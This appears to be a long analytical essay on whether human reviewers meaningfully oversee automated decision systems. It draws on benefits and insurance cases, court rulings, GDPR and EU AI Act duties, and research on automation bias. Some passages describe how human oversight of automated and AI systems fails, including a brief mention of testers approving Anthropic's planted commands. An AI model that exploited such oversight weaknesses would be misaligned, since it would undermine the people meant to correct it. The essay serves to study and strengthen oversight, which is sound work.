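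The reviewers probably do not account for the whole difference. If both groups of cases started out with 93 false accusations and 7 true ones in every 100, reviewers would have had to reject 94 per cent of the false accusations and none of the true ones to bring the error rate among the remaining accusations down to 44 per cent. By comparison, physicians at the end of the heart-sound experiment rejected only 58 per cent of the wrong answers.

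More probably, the cases that reached a person were already stronger or came with better information. For example, a claimant who answered the questionnaire may have been more likely to get a human reviewer, and her answer would have helped whoever read it. The 93 per cent figure also covers fewer than half of the flagged cases, and the rate among the others may have been different. Review may still have helped a great deal, but to find out how much, the agency would have had to send some cases to reviewers at random.

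No individual reviewer took the blame, because there were hardly any reviewers. Government Technology reports that agency officials should have known about a problem with the system's data more than a year before they stopped using the system without human intervention in August 2015. Officials refused to say how or why it had produced so many false accusations. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the state had repaid $5 million by late 2016, an amount a Michigan congressman called small compared with what it had collected. An explainer by the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) cites a later settlement of $20 million. In its reply to an audit of more recent failings, the agency still pointed to its "aging computer system" (Michigan UIA, 2023).

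### Robodebt and the staff who had to defend it

Under Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period and compared the result with what the person had declared while on benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully declared no income for the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000.

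The department had long known that tax records and declared income often disagree. Before Robodebt, a mismatch was only a reason to investigate. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) describes how compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, asked the recipient about the discrepancy and, if that didn't settle it, required the employer to provide more specific pay details. Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from the tax data even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it.

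Staff who dealt with the people who received these debts could explain the calculation, which was just an average. But they often couldn't tell a caller whether her debt was real or in which fortnight she had been overpaid, because the department hadn't collected the payslips that would have shown it. The caller had to find them herself. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so she might need payslips from a job she had left years earlier.

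Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme that she had warned her superiors that the department was pursuing people for money they didn't owe. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an earlier objection from Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, who said in 2014 that the proposal was going forward without testing. Other public servants, whom the report doesn't name, felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left. The Commission considered the harm to these employees serious enough to examine it alongside the harm to recipients.

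The department kept raising debts solely from averages until November 2019, about three years after heavy public criticism began. It wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), or nearly A$2,000 per person. The Royal Commission identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from the scheme.

Ministers and senior officials received most of the blame. The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* reports that Commissioner Catherine Holmes criticised five former ministers. She found that Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, had failed to ask obvious questions about whether the scheme was legal. In a sealed section of her report, she referred some individuals to other bodies for investigation. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had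 breached the public service's code of conduct.

The 2024 findings also describe an attempt to shift blame onto junior staff. The New Daily (2024) reports that some senior officials had delegated large and unsustainable amounts of work to junior staff, and that this was later used to justify the department paying too little attention to the scheme's risks. The same officials had created a culture in which employees felt they couldn't raise those risks.

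### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score the risk that an application was wrong, and an employee reviewed the applications with the highest scores. The employee could clear an application, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that she had to look for problems without any information about why its score was high.

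In a 2020 investigation, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. An employee who couldn't see the indicators couldn't discount this one. She might have taken a high score as a sign that a foreign applicant deserved a closer look, without realising that the applicant's nationality had helped to produce it.

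The model caused only part of the harm. In 2017 the National Ombudsman published *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, a report on the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. People had started the investigation of a childminding agency that brought these families under suspicion. The tax administration also applied an all-or-nothing rule when it reclaimed money. A family that had received €10,000 but couldn't prove it had paid its own €200 share of the fees might have to repay the full €10,000. Under this rule, an employee could ruin a family by reporting even a small mistake.

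As in Australia, someone inside the organisation recognised what was happening. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax administration, wrote in 2017 that it had acted wrongly towards parents in the childminding case and should compensate them. She had the local knowledge that reviewers often lack, but she had no authority over the decision, and her superiors didn't follow her advice.

In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), a parliamentary committee criticised the tax administration, ministers, the parliament that had passed such a strict law, and the administrative courts that had upheld the harsh reading of it for years. The government resigned in January 2021. The Data Protection Authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million, but prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into it.

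### Cigna's doctors and their bulk denials

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, the claim goes to one of the company's medical directors, who are doctors, to approve the denial.

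Accounts conflict on what these doctors saw. Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors signed denials in batches without seeing any patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the same period, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

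The system saved money only if doctors did not read the files. Former executives said that an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay many cheap claims without question. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the procedures the system handled. It expected to deny about 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. At a few hundred dollars each, individual reviews would have cost Cigna more than the denials saved.

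Patients could appeal, and Cigna expected about 5 per cent to do so. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting one would normally require a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

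Cigna disputes most of this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, the company says its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. It calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate and says its doctors would overturn a denial if an appeal showed that the service was necessary. Cigna also denies that a computer made medical decisions. In a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), it describes PxDx as a simple process that uses neither AI nor an algorithm, and says the review takes place only after patients have been treated.

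If the list correctly identifies tests that are never useful for certain diagnoses, a quick signature may do little harm, because a longer review wouldn't change the decision. But in that case, Cigna could have told patients that it had denied their claims by rule. Instead, it had promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and it sent van Terheyden a letter with a doctor's signature.

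Six patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue. Its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but kept the allegations that Cigna had breached its duties to members and broken California law, under which only a qualified health professional may deny care as unnecessary. Hilton quotes the judge rejecting Cigna's view that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he didn't decide how long the doctors spent or what they saw.

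The order also shows how little patients knew about who had decided their claims. Cigna presented evidence that every PxDx denial came with a particular kind of letter and that three of the six plaintiffs had never received one. Those three offered no contrary evidence, and the judge found that PxDx hadn't reviewed their claims. Another plaintiff had received such a letter but says he learned about the system only from ProPublica's article.

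Both sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The proposed timetable would give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected patients, and Cigna until January 2027 to respond. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

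### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of a stay

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns older patients who needed care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. They had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would stay in the facility and what help they would need afterwards.

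Two kinds of employee acted as intermediaries between the estimate and the patient. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) puts the current staff at about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other health professionals, and about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. Coordinators can approve further care but can't deny it. If they aren't sure the care is necessary, they refer the case to a medical director, who examines the patient's clinical information and decides.

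The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of its doctors to cut off care. UnitedHealth replies that only physicians deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. It says nH Predict helps families and staff plan for the patient's discharge.

UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs to be in the facility, although it says the schedule ultimately depends on their clinical judgement. The timing could affect coverage even if the physician never looks at the prediction. If each review had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly ending a patient's coverage, a patient reviewed four times during her stay would have a nearly 19 per cent chance of wrongly losing it. A tool that predicts short stays could therefore increase wrongful denials by prompting earlier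 or more frequent reviews, even if a doctor made every decision. Nobody has shown that this happened at naviHealth.

In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over much of the evidence that could settle the question. The *Order* (2026) covers documents on the tool's purpose and use, its oversight by the company's AI review board, and the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose the source code, which seems reasonable because a coordinator's performance targets may be better evidence than the code of whether she could ignore a prediction without being penalized. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The rise is consistent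 with the plaintiffs' allegation, but a new contractor with stricter doctors could also have caused it.

The remaining legal question is whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs also argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the human review that their premiums were supposed to buy.

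No court has yet decided whether human review failed in a case before the US District Court for the District of Minnesota. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected members. The court expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Who took the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, predicts that blame will often fall on the person nearest the failure. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person with limited control over an automated system who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. Elish draws on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of an Air France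 airliner. In both cases, public accounts dwelt on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the equipment had made those mistakes more likely.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 closely fits her description. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

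The benefits and insurance cases fit the idea of a crumple zone less well. Ministers and senior officials answered for Robodebt, the Dutch government resigned, and the state of Michigan paid. ProPublica named three of Cigna's medical directors and reported how many claims each had denied, but the patients sued the company. The clearest sign of a crumple zone is that senior Australian officials used their overloaded junior staff as an excuse, though they were still criticized.

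The number of victims probably explains much of the difference. One driver's carelessness can plausibly explain a crash, but carelessness could not plausibly explain how clerks in Michigan had independently made 20,965 nearly identical mistakes, so investigators had to look at the people who had designed and approved the process. By that reasoning, a caseworker who wrongly stops one payment based on a fraud model's output is more likely to be blamed than one whose office does the same to thousands of people.

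In the three benefits cases, the affected people were also blamed long before any official was. The agencies treated them as cheats or debtors and made them prove otherwise. Elish's idea concerns operators, but these claimants were blamed for the systems' errors in much the same way, and they had even less control over the systems than operators do.

This section covers only cases that led to inquiries or lawsuits, which makes Elish's prediction look weaker than it may be. If an office blames a single caseworker for a bad decision and dismisses her, the matter may end there, without an inquiry or a lawsuit. Cases in which a worker absorbs the blame, as in Elish's crumple zone, are therefore hard to find in the public record.

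Successful review is just as hard to find, because no parliament investigates when a caseworker phones a claimant, learns that the second name on the lease is his brother's and restores the payment. Suppose 100 agencies use fraud scores and reviewers catch most of the false flags at 90 of them. If scandals occur only at the other ten, every inquiry will describe a failure of human review, even though it works at nine out of ten agencies. We therefore can't learn from case reports how often review works. It is also hard to separate causes using these reports. Robodebt, at about the same time, reduced the checking by officers, changed what counted as proof of a debt and reached far more people, so nobody can say how many wrong debts the old checks alone would have prevented.

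### People who openly front for an AI

Cigna's patients had to go to court over whether a doctor or a computer had decided their claims, but a few politicians have openly said that a machine would decide. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to follow the decisions of VIC, a chatbot he had built with OpenAI's ChatGPT. He would handle the parts of the job that needed a human, such as signing documents. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that a chatbot couldn't legally run for office, and the ballot carried Miller's name. OpenAI took action against the bot for breaking the company's rules on political campaigning. Miller lost the primary with about 3 per cent of the vote.

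If Miller had won, he would have been a nominal approver by choice, and only for as long as he liked. He would have held the formal authority, and a campaign promise couldn't have forced him to obey a chatbot. He would also have kept a good deal of real authority, because he would have decided what to ask. "How should the city cut the library's budget?" can lead to a different answer from "Should the city cut the library's budget?" He could have asked again until he got an answer he preferred, and unless he published every exchange, voters would have had no more chance of noticing than the Dutch police managers who believed they were following an algorithm. OpenAI would also have had some power over the city, since it could change or withdraw the model.

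In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant from the government's online services portal, as a minister that would take over public procurement and free it from corruption. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he legally kept the authority and would have to answer for what Diella did.

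An honestly run automated check could still help in a country where officials have taken bribes for contracts, because software can't be bribed. But the people who write its criteria, supply its data and can overrule it may be open to bribery. A company that loses a tender needs to know who those people are, and a virtual minister makes them harder to identify.

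## What laws and design proposals require of the human

Most laws that call for a human in an automated decision specify little about what that human has to do. Green examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in American courts and child protection.

Twenty of the laws and bills restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and countries such as Kenya, Argentina and South Africa have similar rules. Twelve of the twenty also let the affected person ask a human to reconsider the result.

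Fourteen documents emphasise the human's discretion. Canada, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's decision is likely to have a high impact. The remaining seven say that human input must be "meaningful". None defines the word precisely, but Green finds some common ideas: the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of relying on the output.

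Green thinks all three approaches are weak. An employer can avoid a ban on purely automated decisions by adding someone who clicks "approve". Emphasising discretion changes little, because humans usually had the final say in high-stakes public decisions already, and reviewers often use their discretion badly. Explanations and training, the usual ways to make review meaningful, don't reliably stop people from following a system's wrong answers. A right to human review after the decision helps only claimants who know about it and are able to wait.

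In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS risk scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. This reasoning is confused. As Green points out, a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them, so there is no reason to show judges a score that isn't allowed to change any.

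### Whether the requirement protects a bad system

More seriously, Green argues that human oversight rules make bad systems easier to adopt. An agency that doubts a model's accuracy ought to improve the model or drop it. If the agency can add a human reviewer instead, it may buy the model anyway, and its managers can blame the reviewer when the model fails.

Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it a "second opinion" that staff would review. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and he and his colleagues had chosen to use it.

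In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) apply the title to people who advertise a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human does. The paper is short and polemical and adds no new data, but it suggests asking those who use the phrase what effect the human has and how they know.

Green would instead make agencies justify a model before they use it. The proposal would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the system. For other uses, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision requires and how far the model can be trusted. A well-tested model could make routine decisions with almost no human involvement. If a decision requires judgement and the model is poor, people would decide without it. In mixed cases, people would decide and could use the model only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

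To provide that evidence, the agency would test how people work with the model, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with its own staff. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the model. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council's approval before a department uses surveillance technology. When Green wrote, none of the policies required an agency to test beforehand whether people could oversee the algorithm.

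Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, find the evidence more mixed than Green does, because some studies, including the one in Allegheny County, found that reviewers caught errors. They warn against dismissing human oversight before anyone has settled what would make it effective. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, combines the two positions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It recommends improving human oversight and adding institutional review, such as public approval before deployment. It also argues that systems that violate fundamental rights should be prohibited, no matter who reviews their output.

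Green's advice to redesign or abandon an algorithm that leaves out something essential seems too strict for a benefits office. Nobody can add a field for every fact that a claimant might mention on the phone, such as whose name is on his lease. Even with a better model, someone would still have to collect those facts.

Approval in advance also may not cover the scheme an agency ends up running. When HMRC searched for Child Benefit errors, the rollout had different staff and a later check than the pilot, so a committee that approved the scheme on the pilot's evidence would not have been approving the rollout. Approval would need to lapse whenever an agency changed who reviews the cases or what they can see.

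### How courts look behind the signature

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own safeguards. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, the EU's Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

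An organization can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a token human reviewer. Wagner quotes guidance from Europe's data protection authorities that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the available input and output data. A caseworker who sees only a fraud score would fail that test even if she had the authority to reject it.

The Court of Justice examined an earlier stage of the process in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) recounts that a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her her score and described in broad terms how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

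The German court that referred the case saw that this could leave her unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one if it had decided nothing, and the lender didn't have the information to give one. The Court of Justice therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

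The Court thus judged SCHUFA's role by what usually happened after a poor score, regardless of who signed the refusal. This is close to measuring an override rate and has the same flaw, because a lender that examines every application may also refuse nearly everyone with a poor score if the scores are accurate. But a misjudgement matters less here than it would in an appraisal of the lender's staff. The agency needs a legal exception to keep producing such scores, and the applicant gets safeguards that would be useful to her whether or not the lender examined her application. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, another law firm's commentary, found it unclear whether SCHUFA qualified for an exception.

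The ruling probably extends beyond credit. If a vendor in the EU supplies fraud scores and a benefits office stops almost every payment with a high score, the vendor may be making automated decisions too.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said that its employees had made the decisions, but the court wasn't persuaded that their part was more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as automated. An employer in Uber's position needs records of what its reviewers read and why they agreed with the system.

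Britain has put a similar test into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling determined the result. Under the British regulator's earlier guidance, which Green quotes, the rules already applied to decisions that a human had "rubber-stamped". The Act also permits more automated decisions than before, provided that people are told about them and can respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. British organisations can therefore often automate a decision openly, and may have less reason to hire a nominal approver.

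Washington and California set specific requirements for the human reviewer. Washington lets public agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review" by someone with training and the authority to alter the decision. California's privacy regulations, in effect since January 2026, count a human as involved only if that person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and can change the decision. Neither state's definition requires evidence that the reviewer has ever caught an error. California gives companies that already use automated systems for significant decisions until January 2027 to comply with its rules on those systems.

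### What the claimant can find out

A caseworker who explains a fraud score needs accurate information to give. The Court of Justice set out what an explanation must contain when it ruled on a dispute over a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator had refused a customer the contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her credit standing as insufficient.

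According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used, and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, but it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that the explanation must cover any discrepancy between the actual profiling result and the one the company gave her.

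This suggests a practical way to replace the caseworker's guess about the change of address. Suppose the office stops payments at a fraud score of 70 and the claimant scores 74. His score would be 73 if he hadn't moved, and 58 if there were no second name on his lease. The caseworker can tell him that the second name, rather than the move, put him over the threshold, and he can send proof that the name is his brother's. She only has to run the model two more times, and she doesn't need to understand how it works internally. However, the comparison doesn't show whether a second name is good evidence of fraud, and it can mislead if two facts matter only in combination.

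Companies can no longer withhold information automatically because it is a trade secret. A company that wants to keep protected information from a customer has to give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. This wouldn't help a claimant who needs an answer within days, but it would let someone outside the company check whether the secrecy was justified.

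When a decision is automated, the GDPR guarantees the person affected an explanation of how the score worked. A claimant may therefore have a weaker right to that explanation if his caseworker really decides the case than if the caseworker approves everything. Wilson and colleagues expect most uses of AI to involve some human, and worry that people will learn little about those uses.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

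Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, even when a human made them. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. If such a decision significantly affects someone and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

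The EU AI Act divides responsibility for the reviewer between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, the reviewer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, reject or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

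For systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces from street cameras, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Sterz and colleagues, who analysed the text shortly before its adoption, find Article 14 uneven. It specifies a stop button but not how well a reviewer must understand the system, and it mentions the system's output but not its input. A caseworker could interpret a score of 74 correctly without ever learning that the model had treated a blank field as zero, roughly as happened in Allegheny County.

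The provision on automation bias seems especially weak, because being aware of the bias doesn't prevent it. A warning made no difference to the professionals in the hiring and lending experiment. Sterz and colleagues also ask why the Act mentions this bias but not exhaustion or lack of motivation. Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, but courts may still have to decide whether a particular arrangement is effective.

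### What makes a reviewer effective

Sterz and colleagues offer courts and employers a definition of effective oversight. They hold that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that a reviewer is effective only if she meets four conditions. She must have *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects; *epistemic access*, sufficient knowledge of the situation and her options; and *self-control*, the ability to choose an action and carry it out. She must also have *fitting intentions*, because someone who doesn't want to prevent harm may not use the power she has.

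| Question about the reviewer | Sterz and colleagues | Wagner | EDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she change the result? | Causal power | Authority that she uses regularly | Working override tools, and no fear of using them |
| Does she know enough to spot a mistake? | Epistemic access | Relevant information and qualifications | Explanations, expertise and training on system failures |
| Can she concentrate and act on her own judgement? | Self-control | Support for demanding work | Good working conditions and a manageable mental load |
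| Does she want to prevent harm? | Fitting intentions | Not on the list | Fitting intentions, which targets can undermine |
| Does she have enough time? | Time pressure can undermine knowledge and power | Less time suggests a rubber stamp | Enough time for the type of judgement |
| Does the system suit her work? | Being able to adapt it helps | Having to adapt to it is a warning sign | A clear interface that prompts critical thinking |
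| Is she there to take the blame? | She is responsible only if she has power, knowledge and self-control | Heavy liability is a warning sign | Investigate the whole system before blaming her |

The lists overlap a good deal, partly because the EDPS builds on the four conditions. However, it replaces self-control with "agency", which it explains as being able to override the system when appropriate. Sterz and colleagues were thinking of someone too tired or bored to pay attention, while the EDPS worries about someone who fears the consequences of disagreeing. An office has to guard against both, because a caseworker can have either problem without the other.

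Wagner's list leaves out the human's intentions, which is a serious omission. A caseworker with time, training and full authority might still approve doubtful flags because she has a savings target. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a manager who is supposed to both correct unfair hiring recommendations and invite only the strongest candidates. Giving those jobs to different people would help.

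Sterz and colleagues hold that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. A caseworker who couldn't have known that a score was wrong lacks epistemic access and isn't morally responsible for missing the error, even if her contract makes her liable. This doesn't excuse the manager who decided what information she could see, because more than one person can be responsible.

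The definition is less helpful to an inspector visiting a benefits office. She can check whether the "reject" button works and how many files each caseworker gets, but these checks don't show whether the caseworkers' knowledge is "sufficient", because that depends on which mistakes the model makes and whether the files reveal them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* instead measures effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which an inspector could at least try to estimate.

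*Keeping an Eye on AI* also proposes spreading oversight across several layers. A caseworker checks individual results, a developer looks for patterns over days or weeks, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. This partly answers Green, because the caseworker no longer has to catch every type of failure. She is unlikely to notice from her own files that the model flags one group of claimants too often, but a colleague with a year of data could. This arrangement works only if that colleague can change the model or have it switched off.

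### Proposals for better review, and the evidence for them

The proposal with the strongest support from real decisions is to give reviewers information that doesn't come from the system. Call workers in Allegheny County had such information when their tool showed wrong scores. Because the fault was accidental, it's hard to separate the value of that information from the value of the workers' experience. Experiments have tested explanations of a system's output much more thoroughly, with discouraging results. The EDPS still recommends explanations, and notes that many researchers prefer simple models, such as decision trees, for high-stakes decisions. But it also cites an experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choice of antidepressant less accurate. An office that can't afford both should probably pay for access to payroll records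 before better explanations of the score.

The EDPS and Wagner both want reviewers to have enough time, but neither says how much. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear role, insight into the AI's strengths and weaknesses, a meaningful contribution and contact with other reviewers. The workshops were meant to generate interface ideas, so they don't show whether more time or a better interface would have helped people catch more errors.

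Giving reviewers more time is also the proposal with the most obvious cost. At three minutes each, 2,000 fraud flags a month take 100 hours to review, less than one full-time job. At 15 minutes, they take 500 hours and three or four people. If the department has already counted the savings from smaller teams, it will be tempted to settle for three minutes.

One way to save time is to send people only the uncertain cases. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system uses it automatically. If it has more, a human picks from the set. Experiments have found that restricting people to the set makes decisions more accurate in some tasks.

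In a benefits office, the possible answers might be "fraud", "honest mistake" and "nothing wrong". A 95 per cent guarantee allows the correct answer to be missing from up to 50 sets in every 1,000. If a claimant's set contains only "fraud" and "honest mistake", the caseworker can't clear him, even if he has just explained the second name on his lease. An office using the method would need to let her choose an answer outside the set when she had new facts.

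Reviewers also need protection when they disagree with the system. The EDPS reports that some Polish managers discouraged or prohibited clerks from changing the computer's profiles. Wagner points to European aviation law as a model. That law calls for a "just culture" that doesn't punish front-line staff for decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but doesn't tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations. A benefits office could adopt a similar rule for caseworkers who reject a flag in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

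McLaughlin and Spiess's model gives a reason to expect the rule to work, because it would reduce the extra penalty for contradicting the system. But none of the proposals includes a test of this protection. The protection might also encourage careless rejections, so an office that tried it should check whether the additional rejections were correct.

Planted errors have a longer history in airport security. Staff who screen bags by X-ray use Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and gives them immediate feedback on whether they missed one. The EDPS recommends similar checks for people who oversee automated decisions. The analogy is imperfect because the airport images test whether screeners can find a weapon, while checks on overseers need to test whether they will contradict a system that is usually right. Anthropic's planted commands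 were closer to that situation, and most testers approved them. That exercise measured the problem but didn't test whether repeated planting and feedback would reduce it.

A planted false flag tests a caseworker only if the file, or a call she is allowed to make, reveals the error. Individual results are also too uncertain to rank caseworkers. If a caseworker gets 20 planted flags in a year and rejects 12, her true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. Combining the results of 50 caseworkers would give a much more precise estimate of the office's overall success rate.

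Exposing people to system errors during training can also help. Both the EDPS and Sterz and colleagues cite research on industrial process control in which people who had experienced system failures during training were less prone to automation bias afterwards. Green accepts that training helps somewhat but cites evidence that it doesn't eliminate the bias. Training with errors is cheap and has some experimental support, although a fraud model's mistakes may be harder to recognise than a faulty alarm.

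Most offices examine the cases in which reviewers reject the system's output. The EDPS would have outside auditors also examine how much reviewers rely on the system, which means checking cases where they agreed with it, because the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether they were right. Green objects to guidance that treats frequent overrides as a sign of meaningful review, arguing that an agency should fix or stop using a model that needs overruling that often.

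An audit of cases where the caseworker agreed with the system takes place after the decision, so it can't help a claimant who missed a payment unless the office reopens his case. It can also miss problems that affect small groups. The EDPS suggests checking more cases where the risk is high or the system is unsure, and using the findings to improve both the model and the training. It also discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to build distrust into institutions, for example by rotating the auditors and publishing how well human oversight performed in tests. An office would find it harder to present its caseworkers as a safeguard if it had to publish that they caught 28 per cent of planted errors.

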